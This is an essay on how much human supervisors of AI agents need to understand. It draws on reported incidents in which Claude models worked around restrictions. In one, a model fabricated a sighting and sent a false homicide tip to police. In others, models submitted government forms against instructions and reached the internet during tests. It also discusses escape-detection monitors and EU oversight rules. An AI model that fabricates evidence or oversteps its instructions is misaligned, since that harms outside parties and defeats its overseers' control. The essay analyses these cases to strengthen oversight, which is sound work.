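On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a report on unintended actions its Claude models had taken on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

*Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a police form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not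 prohibit submitting forms.

The model sent the tip on 18 July. The police website's spam filter or staff marked it as spam, and nobody investigated it. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

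A person who had to approve the tip would probably have refused, because even someone who knows nothing about language models can see that nobody should send invented evidence to a murder inquiry. A check of the result might have missed the problem, because the model had been told to invent a task and do it, and it did both. Somebody has to see the action in time and know what it means to the people it affects, but the incident does not show that supervisors need a deep understanding of the machine.

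A record is also not enough if nobody looks at it. Anthropic could later quote the tip word for word, but that did not help the police in July. The company has since turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour. This restriction protects outsiders whether or not anyone understands why the model acted as it did.

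Instructions to stop can fail as well. In *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, Anderson (2026) reports another case from the same disclosure, in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before that step as instructed. The supervisors had foreseen the risk, but their control over the model was too weak to prevent it.

### What European law asks supervisors to understand

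The European Union's AI Act makes some understanding a legal requirement. Article 14 covers AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as some of those used in education or the justice system. Their providers must design them so that the people assigned to oversee them can:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
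- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

The Article requires more than approval, since a person who clicks "yes" without knowing what the system is bad at does not meet the description. But the overseer does not have to understand every step. She could know that an agent often misreads scanned documents, recognise when a result looks wrong and overrule it, without being able to reconstruct how the agent reached that result. The Article mainly requires her to know how the system tends to fail, which is what workers had to learn in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues.

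Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether people can realistically do all this at each decision. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act's approach to oversight suits agents badly, because legislators wrote it before agents were common and because people use agents to get work done with little supervision. They also note that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones, so Article 14 may not apply to them.

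The Article does not yet apply to anyone. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. By then, agents may work for much longer between checks than they did when legislators wrote the Article.

### The case for oversight without full understanding

One of the developers that Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed argued that nobody would need to read an agent's code if people took full responsibility for the tests. They could treat the program as a black box, updating the tests when the requirements changed and having the agent write everything again. Sumner's rewrite of Bun came close to this, and machine-checked proofs go further because checking them involves no guesswork.

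The supervisor then has to understand her own requirements instead of the agent's methods. This is harder when some of them are unwritten, as they were for the manager whose agent deleted a father's record.

Reversible actions reduce the need for understanding in another way. Suppose that running the tests takes 5 minutes, understanding the whole job takes an hour, and the tests miss a fault in 2% of jobs. Even if an hour of study always revealed the fault, the extra 55 minutes would save time on average only if an undetected fault caused more than about 46 hours of work. When someone can restore the old version in a few minutes, she may do better to let the agent make the mistake. This supports Salerno and colleagues' suggestion that permission requests should show whether an action can be undone.

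Undoing a fault helps only if someone notices it in time. A developer can easily reverse a change that nobody has used yet. If customers have relied on it for months, she may also have to repair everything they did with it. Some actions cannot be undone at all, such as telling a secret or sending a stranger a false accusation.

Automated reviewers can examine far more material than people can. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for cases in which models had reached the open internet during tests. At one minute per transcript, people would have needed about 4,000 working years. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had configured the tests wrongly. This was a failure of common ground, but because the people's own belief was false, even a perfect understanding of the models'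 reasoning would not have corrected it. Automated searches can reveal such a mistake when nobody suspects it.

An automated reviewer can also act at once. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a person, who doesn't have to follow the agent continuously.

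These are strong arguments against requiring a person to understand everything an agent does, but weaker arguments for leaving people out. Somebody has to decide what the reviewer should look for, and a reviewer that had enforced only the written instructions might have let the police tip through. Adding more reviewers helps less if they tend to miss the same faults. Two that each miss 10% of faults will together miss 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% if they always miss the same ones. Lumbroso adds that when agents supervise other agents, anyone further up has to take an approval on trust if it comes without a reason.

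How much a supervisor needs to understand depends on the fault. She needs to understand little to stop a plainly forbidden action or reject work that fails a good test, but much more when the agent has done something permitted and passed every test without achieving the task's purpose.

### Testing supervisors with planted errors

The most direct way to test whether understanding makes people better at oversight would be to plant errors in agents' work and see which supervisors find them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers do this to notice when a supervisor's attention is failing, although they warn that it is a form of workplace surveillance. A research study could use the same method with willing participants.

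Researchers would have professionals supervise several agents for a few months on copies of real projects, where mistakes could do no harm. One group of supervisors would only approve or refuse the agents' actions. A second would check results with tests, and a third would also have to understand the work well enough to predict what the agent would do in a slightly different case. In a fourth group, automated reviewers would supervise the agents alone. All supervisors would have the same amount of time, because otherwise those who had to understand the work might find more errors simply by looking for longer.

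The errors should include forbidden actions, unmet requirements, damage to parts of the project the agent wasn't asked to touch, and results that pass every test but defeat the purpose of the job. The researchers would count how many errors each group found in time to prevent harm, and how often it raised a false alarm. They would then repeat the study with agents that work ten times as long between checks.

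The claim that limits on understanding limit automation would gain strong support if supervisors who understood the work found many errors that tests and automated reviewers missed, and if the time they needed for each agent rose about as fast as the amount of work it did. Longer runs would then not let a person supervise more agents without missing more errors. The claim would fail for this kind of oversight if tests and automated reviewers found as many of the harmful errors on their own. It would also be much weaker if better summaries let a supervisor understand ten times as much work in only slightly more time, because understanding would still matter but would no longer limit how much the agents could do.
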